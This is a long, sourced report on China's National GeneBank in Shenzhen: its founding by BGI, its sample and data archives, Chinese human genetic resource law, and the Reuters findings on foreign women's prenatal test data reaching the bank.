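# China National GeneBank in Shenzhen: its data, its operators and the US security concerns

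## How the GeneBank was founded and opened, 2011 to 2016

The China National GeneBank stores biological samples and genetic data in Shenzhen, a southern Chinese city bordering Hong Kong. Four central government ministries approved it in 2011, the Shenzhen genomics company BGI built it, and it opened on 22 September 2016. It is separate from GenBank, the US National Institutes of Health's public database of DNA sequences.

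A genome is an organism's complete DNA. Biologists write it as a long string using four letters, one for each kind of chemical unit, or base. The human genome has about three billion bases, and sequencing means finding their order in the laboratory. A sequence database stores the results as computer files that researchers can search and copy, while a biobank stores physical material (blood, tissue, seeds, cells), usually frozen, for later sequencing or experiments. The word "biobank" once meant a store of human specimens only, but it now also covers collections from plants, animals and microbes (Lee, Jung and Lee, 2016, *Publicly-funded biobanks and networks in East Asia*). The GeneBank is both a biobank and a sequence database, which makes it hard to compare with other institutions.

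Governments have had more reason to keep such stores at home since the Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992, according to Lee and colleagues. Countries then increasingly treated biological resources as their own property instead of a common asset of mankind. The Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on access to genetic resources and on sharing the benefits from them, intensified the competition when it took effect in 2014. China also worried that its laboratories, which were producing tens of petabytes of data a year (a petabyte, or PB, is a million gigabytes), were uploading it to American and European databases. The GeneBank's staff called this a loss of precious data resources in a 2019 slide deck for users, the China National GeneBank's *CNSA国家基因库序列归档系统*. When the GeneBank opened, Cao Yu, a protein scientist in Shanghai, said in the South China Morning Post's *China opens first national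 gene bank* that genetic differences between populations "could be used in both good and evil ways", so it was safer to keep the data in China.

### BGI before the GeneBank

BGI began in Beijing in July 1999 as the Beijing Genomics Institute. That month it joined the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read a complete human genome. The Chinese team took on 1% of the work, about 30 million letters on the short arm of chromosome 3. BGI shared this work with a research centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body. *BIG to CNCB* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes BGI at that time as "a privately-funded non-profit research institution" and says that it and the state centre worked under the same roof.

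BGI and the academy were closely linked. When the academy turned its centre into a full institute in 2003, it took over some of BGI's staff, according to the official history of the Beijing Institute of Genomics. Yang Huanming directed that state institute until January 2008, and by 2011 he was speaking in public as BGI's president. BGI had moved to Shenzhen in 2007 to seek further support from local government, according to Yang and colleagues.

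BGI also had support from the central state. Axios' *Chinese coronavirus test maker agreed to build a Xinjiang gene bank* reports that BGI received a $1.5 billion loan from a state development bank in 2010. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University names the lender as the China Development Bank and found that the loan allowed BGI to buy 128 sequencing machines from the American maker Illumina. The purchase made BGI one of the largest sequencing operations in the world, a year before the government needed an organization to build a gene bank.

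Sources disagree about whether all this makes BGI a state company. BGI told Axios that it is "an independent company owned by shareholders and employees" and that the government neither owns nor controls it. CSET reached a different view after reviewing company filings from 2019 to 2022. It found that state-linked and BGI-affiliated shareholders together control 57% of the company through its publicly traded shares, and that state investment funds have invested in it directly. The 57% combines the state's holdings with those of BGI's own insiders, so it doesn't show how much the state holds alone. CSET also relied mainly on disclosures by the group's listed companies, but a different unit, BGI Research, built and ran the GeneBank. The loan and the government work that followed it are probably better evidence that BGI depends on the state.

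### Approval, money and control

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, approved the bank in January 2011 together with the ministries responsible for finance, industry and health. Shenzhen was to set it up by relying on BGI's research institute, according to the Xinhua reporters 马, 孙 and 肖 in *中国“诺亚方舟”起航* ("China's 'Noah's Ark' sets sail"). The bank was formally founded on 17 June. Qi Chengyuan, who headed the commission's high-tech department, said that it would help China protect and use its genetic resources and safeguard its genetic information. Qi also acknowledged that the bank relied on BGI's data and facilities, as China Daily's *China establishes national gene bank in Shenzhen* (2011) reported.

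BGI and the city planned to raise 15 million yuan, about $2.3 million, for the first phase of operations, according to BioSpace's *Beijing Genomics Institute (BGI) and Shenzhen Set Up National Gene Bank* (2011). The city intended to settle the design and seek central government support in 2011, break ground in 2012 and finish phase one in 2013, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's table of municipal tasks for those years, *深圳国家创新型城市总体规划实施方案（2011-2013年）工作任务分工一览表*. Trial operation did not start until 18 June 2016.

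By then the government owned the GeneBank and BGI Research operated it, according to *China's Shenzhen city greets bio-tech, a new growth lever* (Global Times, 2021). *Beijing’s Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data* (Nye and Sun, 2026), citing a Chinese news report from the week of the opening, says that the central government, the city of Shenzhen and BGI all contributed money. The GeneBank's own entry in an international registry of biodiversity collections describes the bank as "approved and funded by the Chinese government" and mentions no other funder (GGBN, *Details for China National Genebank*). The two accounts may be compatible if BGI's share was small, but neither includes a breakdown.

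Formally, a council of government agencies administered the bank and BGI played a supporting role, according to the South China Morning Post. But the people who ran it day to day came from BGI. Xu Xun, the executive director, also headed BGI Research. Mei Yonghong, the director, was an executive vice president of BGI Group who had worked at the Ministry of Science and Technology and been mayor of Jining before joining the company in 2015. CSET cites both men as examples of the overlap between BGI's leadership and the state. None of these accounts covers how often, if ever, the council overruled them.

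A company that sold sequencing and medical tests around the world ran the GeneBank, a national archive, whereas public bodies run the institutions that Chinese officials named as its peers. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information belongs to the National Institutes of Health. The European Bioinformatics Institute is part of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which European governments fund jointly, and the DNA Data Bank of Japan is also a public body. The GeneBank's operator may have changed since then. The Shenzhen Medical Academy of Research and Translation, a public research academy, says that it took over management in July 2025, but Nye and Sun still name BGI Research as the operator.

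### The building and its equipment

The GeneBank stands at the foot of a hill in Dapeng, on the rural eastern edge of Shenzhen, in a building shaped like terraced fields. Its first phase covers 47,500 square metres. From the first floor to the third, the building houses a hall of sequencing machines, then the supercomputers, then the frozen samples. Staff summed up the design as "three banks and two platforms".

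The first bank is the biobank, which keeps human, animal, plant and microbial samples, some of them in liquid nitrogen. Staff called it the "wet" bank and the second, the data centre, the "dry" one. At the opening, the data centre hosted more than ten databases, on subjects from cancer and birth defects to birds and crops, and the telecoms company Huawei provided its data storage. The third, a "living" bank of whole plants, animals and microbes, was mostly a plan. BGI expected it to preserve around 300,000 plant species, according to its opening release, reproduced on the website of Genome 10K (2016), a consortium that sequences animal genomes.

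The sequencing platform was the part most clearly ready for work. It had 150 BGISEQ-500 desktop sequencers and one much larger machine, a Revolocity worth $20 million. BGI put the platform's yearly output at 5 petabases (5 million billion letters of DNA), enough for 50,000 whole genomes. That is 100 billion letters per genome, enough to read every position in a human genome about thirty times, which is a normal margin against errors.

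BGI made these machines itself. The GeneBank opened with 150 BGISEQ-500s before the model went on general sale, and Mei announced at the opening a target price of 1,000 yuan per human genome, according to China Daily. Illumina had cut the cost below $1,000 two years earlier, and Mei's target was less than a sixth of that. The bank was evidently a showcase for BGI's attempt to stop depending on the American machines it had bought with the 2010 loan.

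The second platform, for synthesis and editing, makes DNA to order from a sequence on a computer and alters the DNA of existing organisms. In 2016 the bank hoped to build a cheap, high-volume "foundry" for this work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The China National GeneBank*, a paper mostly by the bank's own staff, reported that the platform could make ten million bases a year. That is a lot by laboratory standards, and about one three-hundredth of the length of a human genome.

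### Testing the opening figures

In September 2016, newspapers got much of their information about the GeneBank's size from BGI or state media, and the figures differ.

BGI called the GeneBank "billion-dollar" in a release distributed by PR Newswire, and other outlets repeated the phrase. The People's Daily put the investment in phase one at 780 million yuan, the South China Morning Post reported. That is about $119 million at the exchange rate in China Daily's article on the opening, less than an eighth of a billion dollars. BGI may have included the planned second phase or the equipment, or someone may have rounded the figure up to a billion yuan and mistakenly given it in dollars. BGI's release has no cost breakdown, so 780 million yuan is the safer figure because its scope is defined.

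Sources disagree on whether the bank held 10 million samples in 2016 or only had capacity for that many. BGI's chairman, Wang Jian, claimed a collection of 10 million when trial operation started in June, according to Beijing Review's *National Gene Bank Begins Trial Operation* (2016). The September release said the biobank stored "more than 10 million", and Xinhua also reported 10 million samples in store. But Asian Scientist's *China Launches Its First National Gene Bank* (2016) said the bank "will store" that many, and Nye and Sun give 10 million as the capacity of the first phase. Shenzhen's 2011 task table also set a phase-one target of storage capacity for 10 million traceable samples.

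The figure of 10 million samples was much more likely the GeneBank's design capacity than the number it held when it opened. The China Kadoorie Biobank, one of the country's largest medical collections, has taken blood from 510,000 people. That comparison does not rule out 10 million samples, because one donor can supply many tubes and the GeneBank also counts microbes and seeds. But in later descriptions, the bank's own staff refer to capacity. The Chinese abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper gives a capacity on the scale of ten million samples, while the English abstract gives "tens of millions". The number of samples in the freezers in 2016 remains unknown.

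Reported figures for the GeneBank's data capacity differ partly because they measure different things. BGI's release gave the data centre 20 PB of "access capability", which one China Daily article reported as 20 PB of storage. Another, published a day before the opening, reported support for 60 PB of data access (China Daily, 2016). Nye and Sun offer the most likely explanation for the gap, which is that the 60 PB included local copies of public data from foreign databases. This fits the South China Morning Post's statement that the data in Shenzhen had previously been held in the American, European and Japanese databases. If this explanation is right, the GeneBank opened with a large collection of copied data and a far smaller archive of its own, which had reached a little over 13 PB by 2024.

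Either figure was also well short of the original target in Shenzhen's table, which was access to 500 PB by 2013. In the 2016 release, 500 PB was instead promised for phase two.

Phase two was also supposed to expand the biobank to 300 million samples, thirty times the first-phase figure. There is little sign that this happened. In 2021 the bank's director-general, Wang Ren, put the capacity at tens of millions of samples and told Global Times that there was "still a big gap" between its database and those of the US, Europe and Japan. An official profile three years later, summarised in Global Times' *China National GeneBank capable of storing millions of biological samples* (2024), put the capacity in the millions and listed three components: the biobank, the data centre and the sequencing platform. The list did not include the living bank or the synthesis platform, and there was no mention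 of a second phase or of 300 million samples.

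## What the data archive holds and who can use it, 2017 to 2026

Researchers deposit genetic data at the GeneBank through the China National GeneBank Sequence Archive (CNSA), an online database that opened in 2017. Its size is easier to establish than the number of samples in the freezers, because staff have twice published detailed counts. *CNSA* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020) covers everything submitted up to May 2020, and *The China National GeneBank Sequence Archive (CNSA) 2024 update* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers everything up to August 2024. Both teams worked for the GeneBank or BGI, so these are the operator's own figures.

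| | May 2020 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2.6 PB | 16.3 PB |
| Projects | 2,177 | 5,836 |
| Submitting institutions | 108 | 564 |
| Samples described | 334,824 | 1,122,067 |
| Species | 3,079 | 7,521 |
| Assembled genome sequences | 13,890 | 125,855 |
| Scientific papers supported | 124 | 1,581 |

The archive grew by a little over 3 PB a year between the two counts. In 2023, researchers submitted 3.8 PB from 1,249 projects. Some sources give a lower total of about 13 PB for 2024, but this is probably an older count because the difference is roughly one year's growth.

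Most of the records are raw reads, the unassembled fragments of sequence that come off a machine. Researchers also deposit assemblies, in which software has joined the fragments into longer stretches, and variation files, which list where one individual's DNA differs from a reference. Since 2020 the archive has added newer kinds of data, such as maps of gene activity across a thin slice of tissue. Wang, Tan and colleagues discuss these maps at length in their paper, but the maps come from only 59 projects and take up 65 terabytes, about 0.4% of the total.

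### The missing human share

Most of the species in the archive are plants. Wang, Tan and colleagues count 4,499 plants, 1,520 animals and 1,526 microorganisms, which add up to 7,545, slightly more than their stated total of 7,521. A species count gives almost no information about human data, because humans are one species however many people's genomes the archive holds.

The paper's chart of the ten species with the most data leaves out *Homo sapiens*, and its text gives no total for human data. An item is often left off such a chart because its bar would dwarf the others. The 10,000 Plant Genomes Project has generated about 1 PB, and a project on medicinal plants, with some 2,672 species sequenced, has generated less than 0.02 PB, which leaves 15 PB of the archive unexplained. Human data could well be the largest part of that, but this is a guess based on the chart's omission, and livestock,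 crops and microbes could also account for much of it.

### From upload to download

Suppose a laboratory has sequenced a wild plant and wants to publish a paper about it. The laboratory opens an account and registers a project, with a title, a description and the funding source. It then registers the sample, including the species and where they collected it, and describes the sequencing machine and method.

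Next they upload the data files, each with a checksum, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. CNSA's software recalculates the checksum on arrival, and a different result means the file changed on the way. The software also checks the file format and the average length of the reads, and looks for leftover adapters, which are short pieces of artificial DNA that laboratories attach before sequencing. For an assembly, it checks completeness and contamination instead. Curators then review the results and descriptions by hand and write to the laboratory if they find a problem. According to Wang, Tan and colleagues, all this usually takes one to three working days.

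The archive gives every project, sample and data file an accession number, a permanent label that the laboratory can cite in its paper. Project numbers start with CNP and sample numbers with CNS. The laboratory chooses the release date, and before then journal editors and reviewers can see the data through a private link. After that date, anyone can search for public data and download it without an account.

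For some projects, a reader can also trace the data back to the specimen. Guo and colleagues give the example of a project at the Ruili Botanical Garden that sequenced 689 plant species. The page for one of its living samples links to a description of the sample and to the sequencing data, and a researcher can apply to the GeneBank for the living material. Guo and colleagues present this as an advantage over similar databases, and it follows from keeping a biobank and a sequence archive in one institution.

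### Who can see human data

Submitters to the archive choose public or controlled access for each project. Under controlled access, the project description becomes public but the data files don't. Researchers must register and apply for the files through a separate system, CNGB Data Access, and can use them only after a review.

In principle, botanists and medical researchers could each choose either public or controlled access for their data. Human data, however, must pass an additional check before the curators start work. Guo and colleagues mention a review of materials "related to ethics or human genetic resources". "Human genetic resources" is the Chinese legal term for human samples containing genetic material and the data derived from them. The laboratory must pass this review before the archive will release its data or put it under controlled access.

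Guo and colleagues don't say who decides on requests for controlled data. It could be the laboratory that deposited the data, the GeneBank's staff or a committee of both. The omission is significant because BGI Research, which operated the GeneBank when they wrote, also does its own genetic research. Letting the depositing laboratory decide would protect its data from the operator much better than letting the operator's staff decide.

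### The case that the archive is open

For plants, animals and microbes, the archive works much like its American, European and Japanese counterparts. Public files are free, and the only condition that Wang, Tan and colleagues mention is proper citation. The website has had about 15 million visits, from 181 countries and regions. Cell, Elsevier and Oxford University Press recommend the archive to their authors, and it holds data from papers in 380 journals. It has certification from CoreTrustSeal, an international scheme for data repositories.

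The archive also serves large international projects. The Earth BioGenome Project, which aims to sequence all animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have nuclei, lists CNSA among its recommended repositories. The 10,000 Plant Genomes Project began in 2018 and has sequenced more than 2,500 species, covering about 70% of the orders of flowering plants. Botanists anywhere can use its released data. Other groups have used CNSA to share data on 339 species of cycads, an ancient group of seed plants, and on 445 lettuce varieties. The lettuce data come with an online tool for finding genes linked to traits such as leaf prickles.

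This is good evidence that the archive does useful public work, but weaker evidence that it is open in general. CoreTrustSeal certification covers how well a repository preserves and looks after data, and a repository can do both well with files that few people may see. Some of the "global" projects also have close links to BGI and the GeneBank. The bird and fish genome projects have their websites on BGI's domain, and the 10,000 Plant Genomes Project has its site on the GeneBank's. Neither of the two papers gives the split between public and controlled data, so the archive could have public data for most species while restricting access to most of its data by volume.

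When Wang, Tan and colleagues wrote, CNSA had no interface that let programs search and fetch records automatically, unlike the American and European archives. They planned to build one, along with a cloud service for analysing data without downloading it, and were considering using AI to check submissions and answer users' questions. CNSA follows the data formats of the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration, through which the American, European and Japanese archives share their data, but it isn't one of the three partners. A dataset deposited only in Shenzhen therefore doesn't automatically appear in their collections.

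### What Chinese law adds

Chinese law puts human data under separate rules, which have grown stricter over most of the GeneBank's life. The State Council's General Office announced the first of them, a set of interim measures, in 1998, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *Analysis of China's New Regulations for Human Genetic Resources*. Officials made little use of the measures until 2015, when the science ministry published a guide to getting approvals, according to a commentary on a 2022 draft of the rules by Gu, Zhu and colleagues of the law firm Han Kun. The measures also left a large gap because they concentrated on physical samples leaving the country and did not regulate sending data abroad, as the law firm Guantao pointed out in *简评我国人类遗传资源的法律规制现状* ("A brief comment on the legal regulation of China's human genetic resources").

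The State Council's 2019 regulations define human genetic resources as organs, tissues and cells that contain genetic material, together with the information produced from them. Article 7 bars foreign organizations and individuals, and institutions they control, from collecting or storing China's human genetic resources inside the country and from sending them abroad. Article 24 requires that the Chinese partner in joint research with foreigners take a real part throughout, have access to all the records and data, and receive a backup copy.

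The Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, states that China has sovereignty over its human genetic resources. It also requires a Chinese organization to report to the government and submit a backup of the data before giving human genetic information to a foreign party or opening it for general use. An official guide, translated as *Scope and procedures for prior reporting of China's human genetic resources information*, covers genomes, records of gene activity and linked details such as disease and ethnicity. The science ministry's detailed rules of 2023 exempt clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data.

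Before a foreign scientist can get controlled Chinese human data from the GeneBank, the archive's reviewers must approve the request, and the Chinese owner of the data must report the transfer and supply the backup. A Chinese scientist at a Chinese-owned institution needs only the reviewers' approval. A laboratory that wants to make human data public must report before the release, because anyone abroad could then download it. These requirements do not apply to data on plants such as ferns and lettuce.

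The regime also lets the state see what Chinese biobanks contain. Oversight passed from the science ministry to the National Health Commission in May 2024, as Gu, You and colleagues at Han Kun explained at the time. Two years later the commission drafted detailed rules that would require any organization that stores human genetic resources as a platform for research to get the commission's approval. The organization would also have to report each January what it holds, how researchers have used it and how widely it has shared it. Such a report is much less than handing over the genomes themselves, but it would let officials learn what kinds of human material the GeneBank has without covert access.

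### The 2026 revision and the Beijing route

The same draft, which the commission published on 8 May 2026, loosened several controls. *China's HGR Draft Rules Signal Regulatory Easing* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the draft as a move towards lighter regulation, and the Chinese version of the note lists academic data sharing among the activities that would become easier.

Under the ordinary procedure in Article 38, the owner of the data must tell the commission the purpose of the transfer, who will receive the data and what the risks are, and must submit a backup. Article 39 has a simpler procedure for scientists who are publishing a paper or speaking at a conference. They would deposit the data at the China National Center for Bioinformation (CNCB) in Beijing beforehand, and the deposit would count as the report to the commission.

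The article's wording is mandatory (researchers "should" deposit the data before publication), but its heading describes the change as a simplification, and it replaces a longer form. In practice it may still have a similar effect to an order to send everything to Beijing, because few scientists would choose the longer form if they could avoid it. A laboratory that preferred to publish its human data through the GeneBank would have to deposit the data twice or file the full report.

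The commission issued the final rules on 11 November 2026, effective the same day. They have 61 articles, one more than the draft, so the commission made at least some changes. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) reports that the rules still ban foreigners from collecting or storing samples and still require approval for joint research and sample exports. It does not mention deposit at CNCB. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that the chapter on sending samples and data abroad includes simplified procedures. These may be the procedures in the draft's Article 39, but they could equally be others, so whether the Beijing route is now law remains unconfirmed.

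### A much larger archive in Beijing

CNCB is the national data centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' genomics institute. Its main archive passed 100 PB in February 2026. If CNSA kept adding data at its 2023 rate, it held about 22 PB by then.

The Beijing centre's Genome Sequence Archive overtook Shenzhen's archive after May 2020, when Guo and colleagues put Beijing's at 2.3 PB and their own Shenzhen archive at 2.6 PB. Shenzhen's archive grew about sixfold over the next four years, but Beijing's grew much faster.

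These numbers are strong evidence that China does not concentrate its genetic data in the GeneBank. China has at least two national archives, and the one in Beijing, CNCB, is several times larger. When the health commission wanted a single place for scientists to deposit human data before publication, its draft named the Beijing archive. CNCB is probably the greater concern for anyone worried about the Chinese state's access to genomes in bulk.

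The comparison is limited because CNSA contains what researchers chose to deposit, while the GeneBank also has physical samples, other databases and copies of foreign public data. Volume is also a poor guide to sensitivity. A petabyte of fern genomes matters less to security than a few terabytes of human genomes with medical records. The material that most alarmed American officials, genetic data from foreign women's prenatal tests, would be easy to overlook in a total this size.

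### Does the data flow only one way?

Nye and Sun's title refers to China's "asymmetric securitization" of genomic data. The charge is that Chinese institutions have been able to use the world's genetic data while Chinese law keeps Chinese data in China. For years Chinese scientists could download from the American, European and Japanese databases like anyone else, and the GeneBank apparently opened with large copies of them. A foreign company can't set up a biobank of Chinese samples in Shanghai, while BGI could sell medical tests abroad. The health commission's draft shows this asymmetry, with detailed conditions for samples and data leaving China and none for those coming in.

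The charge is largely right about human data but wrong about the rest of the archive, where plant, animal and microbial data are open to anyone. Even for human data, "one way" is too strong, because the law allows exports on conditions. Joint projects can share results with a foreign partner named in their approval, and under the draft, data that is already public would need no further report. The absence of rules on incoming data is also a weaker criticism than it seems, because countries usually let the place where data originates decide what may leave, and the United States has since set its own limits on transfers and access.

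China's stated reason for its controls resembles the US complaint about China. The Ministry of State Security has accused foreign organizations of illegally collecting blood samples under cover of tourism, research and medical testing, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026). The newspaper's main example is a smuggling ring that Guangzhou customs broke up in 2025. The ring had gathered blood from pregnant women in 23 provinces and regions and illegally exported more than 100,000 samples for over 30 million yuan, about $4.5 million.

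That was a large-scale crime, and it shows that samples were leaving the country despite the law. It is weaker evidence of a foreign plan to obtain Chinese genomes, because Global Times doesn't report who received the blood or what they did with it. The takings also come to about 300 yuan ($45) a sample, which would fit a trade in cheap medical tests at least as well as espionage.

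## Foreign women's data and the American warnings, 2018 to 2021

American officials also complained about the use of pregnant women's blood. BGI sells a prenatal test called NIFTY ("Non-Invasive Fetal TrisomY") in at least 52 countries, but not in the United States, and some of its foreign customers' genetic data went into the GeneBank. A Reuters investigation in July 2021, published in full by Global News as *Chinese gene company using prenatal tests to harvest data from millions*, traced the data there. Earlier that year, two US government bodies warned that China could combine genetic data from around the world with AI for economic and military gain.

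### What the test reads

A fetus with Down's syndrome usually has an extra copy of chromosome 21. From about the tenth week of pregnancy, enough DNA from the placenta circulates in the mother's blood for a laboratory to sequence it and count how many fragments come from each chromosome. A slight excess from chromosome 21 suggests the syndrome. By 2021, BGI's prenatal test covered 84 conditions.

The laboratory reads the mother's DNA along with the fetus's because the fragments are mixed together. In an ordinary pregnancy, 85% to 95% of the fragments are the mother's, according to the case report *NIPT detects occult maternal malignancies via cfDNA aberration profiling*. Dennis Lo, the Hong Kong scientist who pioneered this kind of test in 1997, told Reuters that it sequences about a tenth of the mother's genome. BGI also collects personal details. Its processing instructions, which Reuters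 found on a programmers' forum, covered the woman's country, height, weight and medical history, but not her name.

A tenth of a genome is about 300 million letters, but they are scattered almost at random, so the test would probably miss the letter needed to find a particular disease gene in one woman's data. Combining data from many women fills in the gaps, which makes the data much better for studying populations than individuals.

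### How foreign data could reach BGI

*BGI prenatal gene test under scrutiny for Chinese military links*, a September 2021 follow-up by Baldwin and Needham of Reuters, describes three ways in which BGI sells the test abroad. Some clinics take blood and send it to BGI in Hong Kong. In other places, a local laboratory sequences the DNA and shares the data with BGI, which stores it in Hong Kong for five years. Other laboratories run the whole test themselves with BGI's technology, so BGI need not receive anything.

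None of these routes leads to Shenzhen, so the data in the GeneBank must have been sent on. Reuters interviewed four customers in Poland, Spain and Thailand, who had all signed forms allowing BGI to store their genetic data and use it for research. They said they hadn't realised the data could end up in China. One of them, a Polish office administrator named Emilia, had agreed to send her sample to Hong Kong, but her form did not say where BGI would keep the data. She told Reuters she would have chosen another test if she had known.

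### The 2018 study of women in China

In a 2018 paper in the journal Cell, BGI's researchers and scientists from Berkeley and Copenhagen reused leftover tests from 141,431 pregnant women. It was then the largest genetic study of Chinese people. The women came from 31 of China's 34 provinces and 36 of its 55 ethnic minorities, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Largest Ever Study of Chinese People’s Genetics Reveals Insights on Migration Patterns*. The 34 include Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so 31 is the number on the mainland. The study does not appear to have included any foreign women.

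The test had read each position in a woman's genome only 0.06 to 0.1 times on average, so most positions in any one woman's genome were unread. But across 141,431 women, that gives about 8,500 to 14,000 readings of each position, enough to estimate how common a variant is in the whole group. The researchers could then check whether women with a variant tended to be taller, for example, than women without it.

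The researchers linked genes to height and body mass index, and identified variants associated with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and resistance to malaria. They also used viral DNA in the blood to map infections such as hepatitis B. Rasmus Nielsen, the Berkeley biologist who advised them, said the genomes reflected government relocations of people to the west of the country, according to Medical Xpress' *Analysis of largest set of genomes from pregnant women reveals genetic links* (2018). The researchers acknowledged that the data revealed little about any individual and were too sparse to fully analyze about 20% of the genome, Asian Scientist's *Prenatal DNA Tests Yield Population-Level Insights* reported.

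The variant frequencies went into the Chinese Millionome Database, which the GeneBank's database website, CNGBdb, lists as one of its own databases. A frequency table is much less sensitive than the women's individual sequences. But Reuters also described screens in BGI's offices that showed samples from individual Chinese women's tests uploading to the GeneBank in real time. BGI told Reuters that the Millionome project contained no data on women outside the mainland.

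Other Chinese researchers later used data from the study to examine how genetic differences in Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, affect their response to drugs. Nielsen had planned to analyse a million tests with BGI, but he told Reuters that he ended the collaboration soon after the Cell paper because Chinese law had restricted foreigners' work with Chinese genomes.

### The cancer study and the 542 records

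The foreign women's records came from a different project, which BGI researchers described in *Genetics in Medicine* in 2019. Tumours also shed DNA into the blood, often with large pieces missing or duplicated, so a prenatal test that finds abnormalities on several chromosomes may have detected cancer in the mother. Doctors have accidentally found breast cancers, lymphomas and leukaemias this way, according to *Cancer in pregnancy*, a review of advice for obstetricians.

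BGI's researchers wanted to find such cancers deliberately, so they re-analysed 1.93 million tests that its laboratories had processed in 2016 and 2017, about three-quarters of all the tests BGI had run by then. The warning sign was too unreliable alone, so they combined it with a wider search for missing and duplicated DNA and with protein markers of tumours. They flagged 542 women with anomalies that might indicate cancer. Physicians working separately from the study diagnosed cancer in 41 of them.

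The sequencing data went to the GeneBank. The entry, CNGBdb's *Maternal cancer research (Phase II)* (2018), lists a BGI researcher, Jia Li, as the submitter and 6 June 2018 as the release date. The deposit consists of 604 gigabytes of raw reads. That is a little over a gigabyte for each of 542 women, a plausible size for this kind of test, but only about a third of a megabyte for each of 1.93 million, far too little to contain a tenth of a genome. BGI evidently did not deposit the data from all the tests it had re-analysed, at least not under this entry.

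Reuters found the 542 women's data in the GeneBank under seven-digit sample identifiers. The women included customers in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Slovenia and Spain. Local companies have confirmed two European cases. Laboratories in Slovenia and Spain each told Baldwin and Needham that BGI had used one client's data for research in mainland China, with her informed consent. The published accounts do not give the number of foreign women among the other 540.

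### From 542 women to 420,000

BGI told Reuters in September 2021 that only 5% of its NIFTY tests had been on women overseas. Reuters put the total at 8.4 million women, which makes about 420,000 overseas. BGI may not have received data on all of them, because some laboratories handled the tests entirely locally.

Even if all 542 women had been foreign, they would make up about 0.13% of the 420,000. If the overseas share among them was also 5%, the GeneBank's deposit included data from about 27 foreign women. The figure is only illustrative, because Spanish and Slovenian clinics may have followed up suspicious results more or less often than Chinese ones.

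However, the deposit probably understates how much foreign data BGI used. The researchers could flag a woman in Slovenia only after analysing her test, and they presumably analysed many other overseas tests that looked normal. If 5% of the 1.93 million tests came from overseas, that would be about 96,000. This estimate is a better indication of the scale of BGI's research on foreign women than the 542, but it is not a count of foreign records in Shenzhen, because BGI could have analysed the tests in Hong Kong and sent only the suspicious cases to the GeneBank.

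Reuters also had access only to what was visible online. Its findings show that some foreign data reached the GeneBank. They don't rule out a larger collection under restricted access, but no one has published evidence of one.

### BGI's conflicting replies

BGI confirmed to Reuters that the GeneBank had stored DNA data from prenatal tests on women outside China. On 9 July, two days after Reuters published its investigation, BGI (2021) issued a statement defending its record on ethics and privacy. The statement, as quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, said that data from women outside China "are not stored in a gene bank in the Chinese mainland". According to the state-run newspaper Global Times, BGI said that it kept all overseas data in its Hong Kong laboratory and destroyed them after five years.

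In September BGI gave a third answer, telling Baldwin and Needham that it had not used the 542 women's data for other purposes and that its "scientific research only uses anonymised data". This defended how BGI had used the records but did not address where they were. Meanwhile, Global Times' *BGI underscores data protection after report claims its products are ‘under scrutiny for Chinese military links’* repeated the July denial.

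The three could be reconciled on a charitable reading, in which BGI meant that it kept routine results in Hong Kong and sent only research cases to Shenzhen. GenePlanet, the Slovenian company that sells the test, said that under its agreement with BGI no patient data from the NIFTY process would go to mainland China, but also that the woman in the GeneBank had consented to a "research test". However, the July denial made no exception for research cases, so it was false as worded. The five-year rule also does not establish what happened to the GeneBank's copy. The deposit's entry lists its last update as June 2018 and shows no sign of a later deletion.

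BGI said that it never had access to identifiable personal data and could not match genetic data to personal records. Yet someone contacted the 542 women after the analysis. Clinics could have done this using a code that BGI couldn't decode. BGI's statement would then be true, but somebody could still have linked each sample to a name.

Reuters found no evidence that BGI had broken privacy agreements or regulations, but some regulators were still investigating in September. The regulator in the German state of Hesse had made a laboratory called Eluthia suspend transfers of blood and patient data to BGI during its investigation. Slovenia's regulator was also examining the exports, but couldn't issue fines under the EU's data protection law because the country had not yet fully adapted its own laws.

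Reusing prenatal tests for research is common. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2020), several of whom worked for a commercial testing company, used Vietnamese women's tests in *Genetic profiling of Vietnamese population from large-scale genomic analysis*. American consumer genetics companies also sell access to data. Smith and Bernot (2024), in *Government and Commercial Interests in Genomics*, point out that GlaxoSmithKline invested $300 million in 23andMe in 2018 to use its customers' aggregated data. BGI differed in its scale and in its links to the Chinese government and military.

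### Military hospitals and state access

The Reuters report in Global News said BGI had developed the test with the People's Liberation Army, and cited at least a dozen joint studies since 2010. In April 2011, for example, BGI and the army's General Hospital in Beijing began a trial on 3,000 women. A military medical university in Chongqing worked with BGI on at least five more papers, with funding from a government "Military Medicine Innovation Project".

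BGI replied that it had developed the test alone, according to Reuters' *Britain should be concerned at Chinese gene data harvesting, lawmaker says*. The company said that working with military hospitals was not the same as working with the military, and that its Chinese competitors used such hospitals too. CSET's *China's Hybrid Economy* gives BGI's account some support, reporting that a Shenzhen laboratory programme paid for the early development and that the researchers recruited women from local hospitals.

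Reuters and BGI each have a point, because "developed" can mean either inventing a test or trying it out and improving it. Reuters has solid evidence that the army tried out and improved the test, but not that it invented the test or received foreign women's data. But BGI separates hospitals from the military too sharply, since it also worked with the same two institutions on hearing loss and altitude sickness, both problems for soldiers.

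The test's privacy policy allowed BGI to share data when "directly relevant to national security or national defense security" in China. BGI said that the authorities had never asked it for NIFTY data for such purposes and that it had never provided any. Outsiders can't check either claim, and Chinese law might prevent a company from admitting that it had received a request. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to help with intelligence work and to keep secret any such work they know about.

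Lawyers and officials describe this duty with different degrees of certainty. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *China's Collection of Genomic and Other Healthcare Data from America* (2021) says that companies have "no mechanism" for refusing the government's requests. Smith and Bernot write only that the law "may require" companies to hand over data that the government considers relevant to the national interest. There is good documentation of the power to demand data, but not of its use on NIFTY data. This matters less for the 542 women, whose data were already in a government-owned gene bank.

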